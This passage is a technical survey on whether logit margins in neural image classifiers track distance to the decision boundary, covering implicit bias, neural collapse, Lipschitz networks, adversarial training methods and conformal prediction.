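The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights. The vector z depends only on the training data, so the same change works on every network that training could produce. The restriction on m is more serious, since most training sets are far larger. Vardi and colleagues can replace m with the number of inputs that have the smallest margin, but that number can't be known in advance. Their experiments suggest that the restriction is unnecessary. They trained networks on up to d^1.5 random inputs of dimension d, with d between 100 and 1,000. A change much shorter than √d still flipped every input whose margin was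 within 10% of the smallest, a group that included at least 92% of the training inputs. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. To get close to the limit, however, they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far longer than anyone trains in practice.

### Clusters, and ways to move the boundary back

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the earlier theorem to new inputs. It also allows training sets of any size, because its inputs come from k well-separated clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. Networks that satisfy the KKT conditions classify new inputs well, but a change much shorter than √d flips the classification, even though a network exists for which this takes a change proportional to √d.

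Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Feature Averaging* for gradient descent with a finite number of steps, so it doesn't depend on the very slow approach to the limit. When training starts from small weights, each hidden unit learns an average of the cluster centres instead of picking out one cluster. A change to the input of order √(d/k) along the averaged direction then flips the class.

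For these data, the network with the distant boundary is close to the one with ideal logits. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) sets the length of the cluster centres to 1 and shows that no accurate classifier can withstand input changes of length √2/2 ≈ 0.71. The classifier with the fewest errors, which in effect picks the nearest cluster centre, comes arbitrarily close to that limit in high dimensions. For an input near one cluster, its log odds are roughly proportional to the distance from the boundary, and the ratio is again the distance between two means divided by the variance. An ordinary trained ReLU network withstands changes only of order 1/√k. Because the clusters barely overlap, both classifiers can have a training loss close to zero, and the path of gradient descent determines which one training reaches.

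Different labels or a different activation can change that path. Li and colleagues prove that training the same kind of network to distinguish all k clusters, and then merging them into two classes, restores a distance of order √d. Min and Vidal raise the output of each ReLU to a power above 2 and rescale it, an idea from their earlier *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024). They prove that gradient flow then finds a nearly optimal classifier if the clusters are tight enough, although the proof uses squared error. In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a power of 3 came close to the optimum, while ReLU networks with two and four layers, a tanh network and a linear classifier fell well short. Adversarial training and methods that directly maximise the distance change the training objective instead.

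The theorems about nearby boundaries are for two-layer networks and artificial data. In deeper networks, the data also strongly influence where the boundary is close. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) trained a network with ten hidden layers on 100-dimensional inputs in which only one direction carried information about the class. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction and 12.4 when they searched all the directions at right angles to it. For ImageNet photographs, the boundary was much closer for coarse changes than for fine-grained ones. This pattern largely reversed when they swapped the coarse and fine components of the training images.

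### Neural collapse

In Vardi and colleagues' theorem, every training input ends up with the same margin. Papyan, Han and Donoho named a related effect in deep networks "neural collapse" in 2020. They found that if training continues long after a network fits every label, the last hidden representations of all training inputs in a class converge to a single point. The points for the classes become equally far from their common centre and from one another, and the weight vectors of the last layer line up with these points.

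Inputs with the same last hidden representation have the same logits, so complete collapse would leave no differences in margin within a class. The symmetry removes the differences between classes as well. With K classes, if the points are at distance 1 from their centre and the weight vectors have length s, the margin is sK/(K − 1) at every training input. The boundary distances can still differ. For example, let

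h(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1)), f₁ = h − 1 and f₂ = 0.

For inputs of 1 or more, h is 2, and for inputs of −1 or less, it is 0. The boundary is at 0, so the training inputs 1, 2 and 5 are 1, 2 and 5 units from it, but they all have a margin of 1. Collapse has erased the distance information before the last layer, so no function of the logits can recover it.

Most early proofs of neural collapse treated the last hidden representations as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any value. *Neural Collapse Under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min et al., 2025) proves neural collapse for a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow. The proof assumes orthogonally separable data, in which inputs from the same class are less than 90 degrees apart and inputs from different classes are at least 90 degrees apart.

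Real networks do not reach complete collapse, and new inputs spread out more than training inputs. The remaining differences in margin may still correlate with distance to the decision boundary, but they are a by-product of incomplete training. A test of whether the margin ranks inputs correctly by distance should use inputs from outside the training set.

### Networks whose output is a distance

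Another approach is to design the network to output a distance. For a boundary between two classes, the signed distance function is the distance to the boundary, counted as positive in class 1 and negative in class 2. It changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere.

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) studies networks whose layers guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The absolute output of such a network is never larger than the distance to the decision boundary. If the network is the signed distance function, the two are equal, and moving from x by f(x) against the gradient leads exactly to the boundary, so a single-step attack finds the nearest point where the class changes.

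Restricting networks to 1-Lipschitz functions does not limit which decision boundaries are possible, since dividing any network by its Lipschitz constant leaves its decisions unchanged. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on photographs with random labels. However, the restriction prevents a network from lowering cross-entropy by scaling up its logits, as an ordinary network can, so a larger margin at a training input forces the boundary to be farther away.

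Béthune and colleagues multiply the output by a constant τ before computing cross-entropy. An ordinary network could undo this scaling by adjusting its weights, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't, so the choice of τ affects what it learns. With a small τ, training maximises the average guaranteed distance, even if many inputs end up on the wrong side of the boundary. For some pairs of classes that don't overlap at all, the result is hardly better than guessing. With a large τ, training favours accuracy. A small convolutional network with a well-chosen setting reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10, which is respectable for its size but well below the best ordinary networks.

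When a 1-Lipschitz network is trained with cross-entropy, its output is still only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, not the signed distance itself. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues proposed unitary-gradient networks, which keep the length of the gradient at exactly 1 rather than at most 1, including the gradient of the difference between any two logits. The margin of a multi-class network can then approximate the distance in a single forward pass.

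The margin equals the distance to the boundary only if the gradient has length 1 almost everywhere and the margin falls all the way to zero along the shortest route to the boundary. The previous section's zigzag network meets the first condition, with a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at its kinks, but its margin can be tiny far from the boundary because it doesn't meet the second.

### Why these networks avoid ReLU

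Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that if every weight matrix in a ReLU network has a norm of at most 1 and the gradient of the output has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function. Backpropagation computes this gradient by starting from the output weights and working backwards, multiplying by a weight matrix at each layer and setting the entries of units that are off to zero. Neither operation can lengthen the vector, so if its final length is 1, no step has shortened it. Every unit in the last hidden layer with a nonzero output weight must therefore be on for almost all inputs. A ReLU that is always on returns its input unchanged, so that layer is linear, and the same argument then applies to the layer before it.

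The theorem does not say that ReLU networks cannot compute signed distance functions. Suppose class 1 consists of the inputs below −1 and above 1. The signed distance function for x > −1/2 or so is easy to misjudge by eye, but on the whole line it is simply

|x| − 1 = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1,

which is a ReLU network with two hidden units. But its two weight matrices each have a norm of √2, so multiplying the layer norms gives a Lipschitz constant of 2 when the true value is 1. If both norms must be at most 1, the steepest such function that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute has a slope of 1/2, and its output guarantees only half the true distance.

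Béthune and colleagues therefore use GroupSort, an activation from the paper by Anil and colleagues that sorts hidden values within small groups. Sorting only rearranges the entries, so the gradient keeps its length. For example, a GroupSort network can compute |x| with two weight matrices that each have a norm of 1. The first produces the hidden values x/√2 and −x/√2, which GroupSort sorts into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The output weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then combine these into |x|.

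### Designs that cap the logits

Many current networks have a feature that works in the opposite direction. Most transformers, the design behind large language models, normalise the last hidden representation just before the final layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the n entries of h and divides by their standard deviation:

uᵢ = (hᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The squares of the uᵢ add up to n · variance/(variance + ε), which is less than n, so u is never longer than √n. (Layer normalisation usually also multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds another, but one can absorb both into the final layer.) With logits f_k = w_k·u + b_k, the gap between any two classes satisfies

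f_i − f_j ≤ √n · ‖w_i − w_j‖ + |b_i − b_j|.

This cap holds for every input. Along a ray to infinity, h grows in proportion to α, but so does its standard deviation, so the logits typically approach constants and confidence stays below 1. This is why the theorem by Hein and colleagues does not cover such networks. The difference may not matter in practice. With 4,096 entries, weight differences of length 1 and equal biases, the cap is 64, and with two classes a margin of 64 gives the other class a probability of about 10⁻²⁸.

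The cap matters more for distance, because a bounded margin cannot be proportional to a distance that grows without limit. For example, in two dimensions, let f₁(x) = 10x₁/‖x‖ and f₂(x) = 0, so that the boundary is the line x₁ = 0. Dividing by the input's length makes the margin depend only on the input's direction.

| Input | Logit margin | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 7.1 | 1 |
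| (1, 100) | 0.1 | 1 |
| (100, 100) | 7.1 | 100 |
| (0.01, 0) | 10 | 0.01 |

For the network in the last row, the margin depends only on the angle between the input and the boundary. Even the lower bound on distance can become useless, because an input with the largest possible margin can be arbitrarily close to the boundary. This network has no finite Lipschitz constant near the origin. The ε in layer normalisation makes the constant finite, but with the common value of 10⁻⁵, it can still magnify small differences by a factor of up to about 316.

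Logit normalisation, which people use mainly to help detect unfamiliar inputs, applies a similar idea to the logits themselves. During training, it replaces the logit vector f with f/(τ‖f‖) in the cross-entropy loss. The new vector always has length 1/τ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its margin is at most

(1/τ) · √(K/(K − 1))

for K classes, with equality when all the logits except the largest are equal and the logits add up to zero. For ten classes and τ = 0.04, the cap is 26.4. Training can no longer lower the loss by scaling up the logits, which removes the growth with training time in the two-neuron example.

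But the cap applies only to the normalised logits. Multiplying the raw logits at each input by any positive function s(x) changes neither the decisions nor the loss, but it can put the raw margins in almost any order. The loss therefore no longer determines the size of the raw margin, and any link between that margin and distance has to come from the architecture or the path of training. Dividing the margin by ‖f‖ removes the ambiguity, but the normalised margin is again bounded.

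## How well logit margins track distance in trained networks

Neither the loss nor the usual architectures force the logit margin to rank inputs by their distance to the decision boundary, so whether it does must be measured for each network. Measurements on adversarially trained image classifiers mostly show that it does. In 45 of the 47 networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, the margin and an estimate of the boundary distance put more than 80% of image pairs in the same order. Across networks, however, larger margins can go with smaller distances, because adversarial training tends to shrink the logits while moving the boundary farther away.

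### Measuring margin consistency

As an earlier example showed, a margin cut-off fails at some distance if even one pair of inputs is ordered differently by margin than by distance. For a margin-consistent network and any chosen distance ε, Ngnawé and colleagues show how to find a cut-off that flags exactly the inputs in a finite set that lie within ε of the boundary. The cut-off is the margin of the farthest of these inputs.

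A real network is unlikely to satisfy the condition for every pair. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, measures how close it comes. It is the share of pairs that margin and distance put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs are in the same order, and a τ of 0.28 means that 64% are, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

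Ngnawé and colleagues measured the distances with the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack. Like DeepFool, FAB repeatedly moves to a linear approximation of the boundary, but it also pulls each step back towards the original image to keep the total change small. They ran it with no limit on the size of the change, on all 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Most of the networks came from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained classifiers. For these networks, they measured distance in the maximum norm, ℓ∞, and called an image fragile if the boundary was within 8/255, a change of at most eight grey levels in each pixel value.

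### Results for 47 networks

Two of the CIFAR-10 networks, DI0 (trained with MMA) and XU80 (trained with DyART), differ from the rest. One row of the main table credits DI0 to the wrong paper. An appendix adds networks trained against ℓ₂ changes, with a fragility limit of 0.5. It also adds networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a limit of 4/255 and 1,000 test images.

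| Networks | Kendall τ | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞: DI0 (MMA) | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞: XU80 (DyART) | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞: 17 others | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞: 13 networks | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂: 10 networks | 0.66–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 | 6–22% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞: 5 networks | 0.63–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 25–36% |

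AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen fragile image has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen robust one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the share of robust images that are also flagged when the cut-off is high enough to flag 95% of the fragile ones.

The AUROC values look better than the correlations because they count only pairs on opposite sides of the distance limit. Two images at nearly the same distance are easy to put in the wrong order, but they are usually on the same side of the limit, so the mistake doesn't affect the AUROC. For most of these networks, the margin is therefore a good but imprecise filter. Catching at least 95% of the fragile images typically means also rechecking about a fifth of the robust ones.

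A network's τ does not depend on how robust it is. XU80 withstands attacks of size 8/255 on 64% of test images and has a τ of 0.43, while one CIFAR-100 network withstands them on only 19% and has a τ of 0.83. Unequal weight vectors in the last layer are not the main cause of low τ. Replacing the logit margin with the exact feature-space distance raised τ from 0.28 to 0.32 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.45 for XU80, and changed it by at most 0.03 for the other networks.

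The relationship between margin and distance varies greatly across networks. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, the margin cut-off that catches 95% of images within 8/255 of the boundary ranges from 1.20 to 11.04. Both extremes come from ResNet-18 networks that were trained differently. An image with a margin of 5 would count as safe in one and fragile in the other. Using a cut-off therefore requires calibrating it separately for each network by attacking a sample of images.

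Ngnawé and colleagues attacked a few hundred random images and chose the margin cut-off that best reproduced the share of those images that were both correctly classified and robust. They then applied the cut-off to the whole test set to estimate robust accuracy. For most networks, 300 attacked images brought the average error in the estimate below 2 percentage points, but the method was inaccurate for DI0 and XU80. Estimating a share is easier than ranking individual images because robust images below the cut-off offset fragile images above it in the count.

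The results are not specific to ReLU networks. Three of the CIFAR networks are XCiT transformers, which use the smooth GELU activation, and their correlations are 0.71, 0.75 and 0.81. A transformer also has the lowest ImageNet correlation, 0.63. Xu and colleagues report that XU80 uses Swish, another smooth activation. Both the consistent and the inconsistent networks therefore include some without ReLU, so linear regions cannot be what makes the margin track distance. Ngnawé and colleagues tested only the margin, so their correlations are not evidence that the maximum logit tracks distance.

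### How MMA and DyART train a network

Both exceptions come from methods that try to enlarge the distance to the decision boundary. Ordinary adversarial training instead limits the change to an image to a fixed length ε. For each training image, it searches within that limit for the change that raises the loss most, then trains on the changed image.

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a different perturbation length for each image. For a correctly classified image, the method runs an attack, searches along the direction it found for the point where the class changes, and treats that point as the nearest boundary point. If the point is closer to the image than a chosen limit d_max, training lowers the cross-entropy there, which pushes the boundary away from the image. Training uses the ordinary loss for misclassified images. DI0 has the same clean accuracy, 84.36%, as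 the paper's network trained with d_max = 32/255.

Training with only the loss at boundary points made the logit margin very flat between an image and its attacked version, so the attack had trouble finding the boundary. Ding and colleagues therefore added the ordinary loss at the original images, with a weight of one third, which made the margin steeper along most of the paths between these pairs.

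DyART, the method of Xu and colleagues, puts the loss on the distance R itself. On CIFAR-10 its value for each correctly classified image is

exp(−3R)/3 if R < 16/255, and 0 otherwise.

Images more than 16/255 from the boundary add nothing to the loss, and closer images add more. Lowering this loss requires knowing how an image's distance to the boundary, R, changes with the weights. Xu and colleagues proved that R grows at a rate equal to the rate at which the logit margin rises at the nearest boundary point, divided by the norm of the margin's gradient there. They replace the exact boundary with a smoothed one that is slightly closer to the image and takes less computation to find, and they add ordinary cross-entropy on the original images to the loss.

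In both methods, the part of the loss that moves the boundary depends on what the network computes at the boundary. The logits at the original image enter the loss only through ordinary cross-entropy, which links them to a probability, not a distance. This is at most part of the explanation for the weak correlations. TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, also combines an accuracy term at the original images with a separate robustness term, yet the two TRADES networks on CIFAR-10 have correlations of 0.74 and 0.75.

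### Do these methods explain the exceptions?

A more specific explanation is that ordinary adversarial training can leave hard images close to the boundary. Ding and colleagues proved that if an image is farther than ε from the boundary, a successful step of this training raises a lower bound on its distance. If the image is closer than ε, the step raises only an upper bound, and the distance may shrink. In an experiment with ℓ₂ perturbations, 37.8% of training images were still within 0.05 of the boundary after ordinary adversarial training, while others had moved farther away than the perturbation length used in training. With MMA, 20.4% were still within 0.05.

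Xu and colleagues saw the same effect in single training steps. They took two partly trained networks and calculated whether the boundary moved towards or away from each image in a batch. Under ordinary adversarial training, it moved towards about 29% of the images that were already within 8/255 of it. Among images within 4/255, DyART reduced the share from 29.2% to 15.3% on the network that had no previous adversarial training.

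Ordinary adversarial training may help create the correlation between logit margin and distance that it is known for, because easy images get large margins and gain distance, while hard images get neither. MMA and DyART give hard images more distance without necessarily giving them larger margins, which would weaken the correlation.

The ℓ₂ results suggest that this is not the full explanation. One of the ten ℓ₂ networks is labeled DI02 and has the same architecture as DI0, so it is presumably also an MMA network. Its τ of 0.66 is the lowest of the ten but close to the next lowest, 0.69, and its AUROC is 0.96. If enlarging distances directly were enough to break the correlation, both values should be much lower.

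For DyART, we can rule out two other causes: the extra generated images used to train XU80 and its WideResNet-28-10 architecture. WA80, another CIFAR-10 network in the comparison, shares both features and has a τ of 0.74. The training method is therefore the main candidate explanation for XU80, along with details such as the smoothed boundary and the cut-off at 16/255. Testing this would require pairs of networks that differ only in training method, for both norms.

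### What the last hidden representation retains

In both exceptions, the network still has information about distance that the logit margin misses. Ngnawé and colleagues took 5,000 training images, estimated their boundary distances with an attack, and trained a small network with five layers to predict the distance from the last hidden representation. They call its output a pseudo-margin. On the test images, it did much better than the logit margin:

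| | DI0: logit margin | DI0: pseudo-margin | XU80: logit margin | XU80: pseudo-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall τ | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Robust images flagged | 83% | 51% | 83% | 33% |

The improvement also shows that bad distance estimates do not fully explain the low correlations. If the estimates for DI0 were mostly noise, no function of the hidden representation could predict them this well on new images. Still, both pseudo-margins have lower correlations than the plain logit margin in any of the other CIFAR networks, and each requires thousands of attacks before it can be used.

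Ngnawé and colleagues hypothesized that the margin tracks distance in the other networks because the layers before the last preserve distances locally. To test this, they measured the distance in feature space between each image and the boundary point that the attack found. This distance correlates with both the image's boundary distance and its logit margin.

One would expect this result if the hypothesis were true, but the test is weak. The layers could stretch distances by very different amounts for different images and still produce a positive correlation. The test also compares only the two ends of each path, so it could miss a fold in between, like the one in the earlier zigzag example.

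### What distances from attacks can show

An attack gives only an upper bound on an image's distance to the decision boundary. If the attack finds a short distance, the image is fragile, but a long distance may only mean that the attack missed a closer point on the boundary.

Ngnawé and colleagues checked FAB against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. For each network, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and more than 8/255 from the boundary according to FAB with its accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100. This suggests that FAB estimates the share of fragile images at 8/255 well, but it doesn't test whether FAB correctly orders the images on either side of that distance, which also affects τ.

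Xu and colleagues checked whether individual boundary points could be the nearest ones to an image. At a nearest boundary point, the gradient of the margin must line up with the change to the image that leads there, which is easy to check. With 100 steps, FAB found points that roughly met this condition for about 85% of correctly classified images in the ℓ∞ norm and over 90% in ℓ₂. Meeting the condition means only that no boundary point in the immediate neighbourhood is closer to the image. There may be a closer one elsewhere.

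The MMA results show how much measured robust accuracy can depend on the attack. Ding and colleagues used 320 attacks on each image, including attacks they had designed against other networks, and measured an accuracy of 47.18% at 8/255. Ngnawé and colleagues list 41.44% for DI0 in their table. If these are the same network, as their identical clean accuracy suggests, then about 6% of the test images can be changed to fool the network in ways that all 320 attacks missed.

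Random errors in the distances would make the measured correlations too low, but systematic errors could make them too high. For example, an attack that tends to overshoot more when it starts from an image with a large margin will overestimate the distance more for those images. Researchers could check for this on small networks, where exact solvers can compute the true distance.

### The boundary around ordinary networks

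All of these correlations are for networks that had some form of adversarial training. Ngnawé and colleagues studied only these networks because, in an ordinary network, practically every image is within 8/255 of the boundary, so a cutoff at that distance would put almost all images in the same group.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how large the difference is. They took two ResNet-50 classifiers for CIFAR-10, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training, and 100 test images that both classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest ℓ₂ change that altered the class. Their accuracy figures imply these counts:

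| Distance (ℓ₂) | Images farther away, ordinary training | Images farther away, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |

Distances to the decision boundary in the ordinary network are short, but they vary. Roughly half of the images are closer than 0.1, and most of the others are between 0.1 and 0.25. The margin may therefore still rank the images correctly by distance, even if none of them is robust by the usual standard. The correlations for adversarially trained networks do not establish whether it does, and several differences in geometry make it risky to apply them to the ordinary network.

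In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool after every pass through the training data to estimate the distances of 1,000 images to the decision boundary. In a convolutional network for photographs of clothing, the average distance jumped after the first pass and then fell for the rest of training, even while test accuracy was still improving. This happened for both training and test images. When adversarial images made up half of each training batch, the average distance stayed much higher, and the decline started later and was smaller. On handwritten digits, the average rose slightly. Mickisch and colleagues say that CIFAR-10 gave similar results, but they show graphs only for the two simpler datasets.

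They also found that misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, although the networks usually gave both groups high confidence. This is only indirect evidence that logit margins can track distance poorly in ordinary networks. Softmax confidence saturates, so the logit margins of the two groups may have differed more than their confidences did.

The boundary is close to images in many directions. After finding the nearest boundary point, Paiton and colleagues searched for the next nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, and repeated this until they had 50 directions. In the ordinary network, even along the tenth direction, the boundary was within 0.25 of 89 of the 100 images. It usually stayed close in directions between these too, which is evidence against the boundary reaching images only through isolated spikes.

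Still, 50 directions are few in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Mickisch and colleagues describe earlier work which found that random changes to an ordinary image rarely alter its class. A network can therefore look stable under random noise even when the boundary is very near, so the logits' response to such noise is weak evidence of how far away the nearest boundary is.

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature near 50 images and found that adversarial training also makes the boundary much flatter, especially close to the images. For these measurements, they trained networks with ELU, a smooth activation, because the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces and has zero curvature except at the kinks. The training method affected distance and curvature far more than the architecture did.

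A flatter boundary should make the nearest boundary point easier to find, and it is one of the conditions for the gradient to lead almost straight there. But flatness does not determine how fast the margin falls along the way. In the earlier network with f₁ = 10·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and f₂ = 0, the boundary is a single point, so it has no curvature, yet the margin falls ten times as fast on one side as on the other.

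### Smaller logits, larger distances

Adversarially trained networks have smaller logits than ordinarily trained ones, even though their decision boundaries tend to be farther from the inputs, so logit size does not measure distance on a common scale across networks. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-18 classifiers trained in these two ways in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks had an accuracy of 94.5% on unchanged images and 0% under attack, while the adversarially trained networks had 74.0% and 41.5%. Both the maximum logits and the logit margins were much smaller in the adversarially trained networks. Most of their margins were below 5, and the most common values were close to zero.

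Seguin and colleagues measured accuracy under attack, not distance, but their results strongly suggest that the boundary was within the attack size of every image in the ordinary networks and farther away for many images in the adversarially trained ones. Using raw logits to rank the two kinds of network by boundary distance would therefore give the wrong order. The margin divided by the boundary distance is the average rate at which the margin falls along the shortest route to the boundary, so a smaller margin at a larger distance means that the margin falls more slowly on average along that route.

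Within an adversarially trained network, images with larger margins were much more likely to survive the attacks, in line with the correlations that Ngnawé and colleagues found. In the ordinary networks, no image survived, whatever its margin.

Logit size can also fail to track distance during training. The maximum logits of the ordinary networks grew quickly early in training, when Mickisch and colleagues found that the boundary moved closer to the images. The two studies used different networks and data, so this comparison is only suggestive. In the adversarially trained networks, the maximum logits on training images became large late in training while robustness stayed high, but those on test images remained mostly small. A logit cut-off calibrated on training images would therefore be wrong for new ones.

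The two kinds of network also rank images differently by confidence. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by confidence and counted those whose rank differed between two networks by more than half of the full range. The share was 11.8% between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks tended to give higher confidence to objects on plain backgrounds. So even if the margin ranked images correctly by distance in both kinds of network, an image far from the boundary in one could be among the nearest in the other.

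Seguin and colleagues' most direct test of logit size used distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the logits of an existing one (the teacher). All students were trained only on unchanged images. A student that copied all the logits of an adversarially trained teacher had 30.4% accuracy under attack. The researchers then made hybrid targets by keeping the teacher's ten logit values for each image but assigning them to the classes according to an ordinary network's ranking. This kept the maximum logit and the logit margin the same for every training image. Students trained on the hybrid targets correctly classified 87.9% of unchanged test images and none of the attacked ones.

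## Logit size as a measure of difficulty

In most adversarially trained image classifiers, the logit margin ranks images fairly well by their distance to the network's decision boundary. But people who look at logits often want to know how difficult a case is. Difficulty has at least four meanings in this literature, none of which is distance to a network's own boundary. Logits can still help predict errors, although the margin and softmax confidence usually predict them better than the maximum logit or the free energy.

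### Four meanings of difficulty

An input may be difficult in the sense that

- the network misclassifies it;
- its true class ranks low when the network orders the classes by probability;
- people disagree about its class;
- it is close to the true class boundary, where the correct label changes.

The network's own boundary depends only on the network, so an input can be far from it and still be difficult in any of these senses. In the section on training, the two equal Gaussian classes have means one unit on either side of the boundary and a standard deviation of 1. An input 3 units from the boundary has an ideal margin of 6, but about one in 400 such inputs belongs to the other class. The best possible classifier gets those inputs wrong with 99.8% confidence. People can also disagree about the label of an input with a large margin. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans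 and Staats, 2022) mentions an ImageNet photograph that prominently features both a dog and a pile of cherries. A network may choose "dog" by a wide margin, but that doesn't settle what the label should be.

The true class boundary is normally unknown, so Kindermans and Staats generated images for which a program can compute the correct label. Each image shows a curve determined by a short list of numbers, and its class depends on whether the curve crosses itself. They estimated an image's distance to the true boundary as the smallest change to those numbers that altered the correct label. After training on 66 million images, a ResNet-34 classified 98.75% of test images correctly. The images it got wrong were mostly hard in the fourth sense too, since 53% of them were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 6% of ordinary images.

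The network's own boundary, by contrast, was close to most images, easy or hard. Pixel changes with an ℓ₂ length of 0.15, which are very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%. The images that this attack turned into errors were about as far from the true boundary as ordinary ones. Kindermans and Staats then attacked the numbers that define the curves instead of the pixels, so every altered image still showed a proper curve. Accuracy never fell below 94.8%, and the remaining errors were closer to the true boundary than ordinary images were.

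A similar result holds for whole networks. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) examined whether networks with larger boundary distances classify new data better. In general they do not, but the distances become predictive when the search for the boundary is suitably constrained. Differences in units do not explain the failure, because all the networks share the same input space, as *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out. Both results suggest that boundary distance is a poor measure of difficulty because the nearest boundary point usually lies in a direction in which natural images do not vary.

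Confident errors can also be close to the boundary. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) attacked 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The attacked images had very large logits, with a larger negative free energy than unaltered ones in about 98% of pairs. Yet a successfully attacked image is at most 8/255 from the boundary, because the original image is within that distance of it and has a different predicted class. Practically every attack of this size succeeded in the four networks for which Kalita and Singh give success rates.

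### How conformal prediction uses the free energy

Akhavan Attar and colleagues define difficulty as the rank of the true class, so a correctly classified image has difficulty 1. They use the free energy to improve conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of classes instead of a single one. It works as follows:

1. Choose a score S(x, y) that is larger the worse class y fits input x.
2. Compute the score of the true class for each of n labelled inputs that the network did not train on.
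3. For a chosen error level α, take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these scores as the threshold q.
4. For a new input, output every class whose score is at most q.

If the new input comes from the same source as the n calibration inputs, the set contains the true class with a probability of at least 1 − α. (Strictly, the inputs must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.) This holds for any score, but a bad score gives large sets. The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so the sets may contain the true class for 99% of inputs overall but miss it for nearly every hard image.

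Two common scores use the softmax probabilities. LAC is one minus the probability of class y. APS is the total probability of all classes more likely than y, plus a random fraction of y's own probability. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the least likely class has a LAC score of 0.9 and an APS score between 0.9 and 1.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues multiply the APS score by

G(x) = log(1 + exp(−F(x))),

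which is almost equal to the negative free energy −F(x) once that exceeds a few units. This has the same effect as giving each input its own threshold, q/G(x), for the original score. For example, they show two CIFAR-100 images with negative free energies of 32.49 and 14.08. If q were 12, the first image's set would admit scores up to 0.37 and the second image's set scores up to 0.85. The image with the larger logits would get the smaller set.

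The proof that the guarantee still holds after this change does not involve the decision boundary, and it works for any fixed positive function of the input in place of G. The sets shrink on average if G tends to be large for images where a small set is enough. Whether the free energy has this property must be tested empirically. The method can therefore be useful even though logits are not proportional to boundary distance.

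### Results by rank of the true class

Akhavan Attar and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. The table gives the average number of classes per set at an error level of 1%. For APS, coverage (the share of sets that contain the true class) was the same to two decimals with and without the free energy.

| Rank of true class | Images | Coverage, APS | Set size, APS | Set size, APS with energy | Set size, LAC |
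|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,990 | 1.00 | 39.08 | 32.31 | 10.77 |
| 2–3 | 2,547 | 1.00 | 38.38 | 34.96 | 21.47 |
| 4–6 | 638 | 1.00 | 37.86 | 36.46 | 32.07 |
| 7–10 | 306 | 1.00 | 37.66 | 37.09 | 38.18 |
| 11–100 | 453 | 0.76 | 37.49 | 37.84 | 46.90 |
| 101–1,000 | 66 | 0.00 | 37.82 | 38.45 | not given |

(The LAC figure for ranks 11–100 is a weighted average of three narrower groups.)

Adding the free energy shrinks the prediction sets for correctly classified images by 17%. For the hardest images, it adds less than one class per set and does not improve coverage, so nearly all of the benefit comes from easy images. The benefit also depends on the error level. At 10%, adding the free energy made the APS sets slightly larger, with 1.66 classes instead of 1.60.

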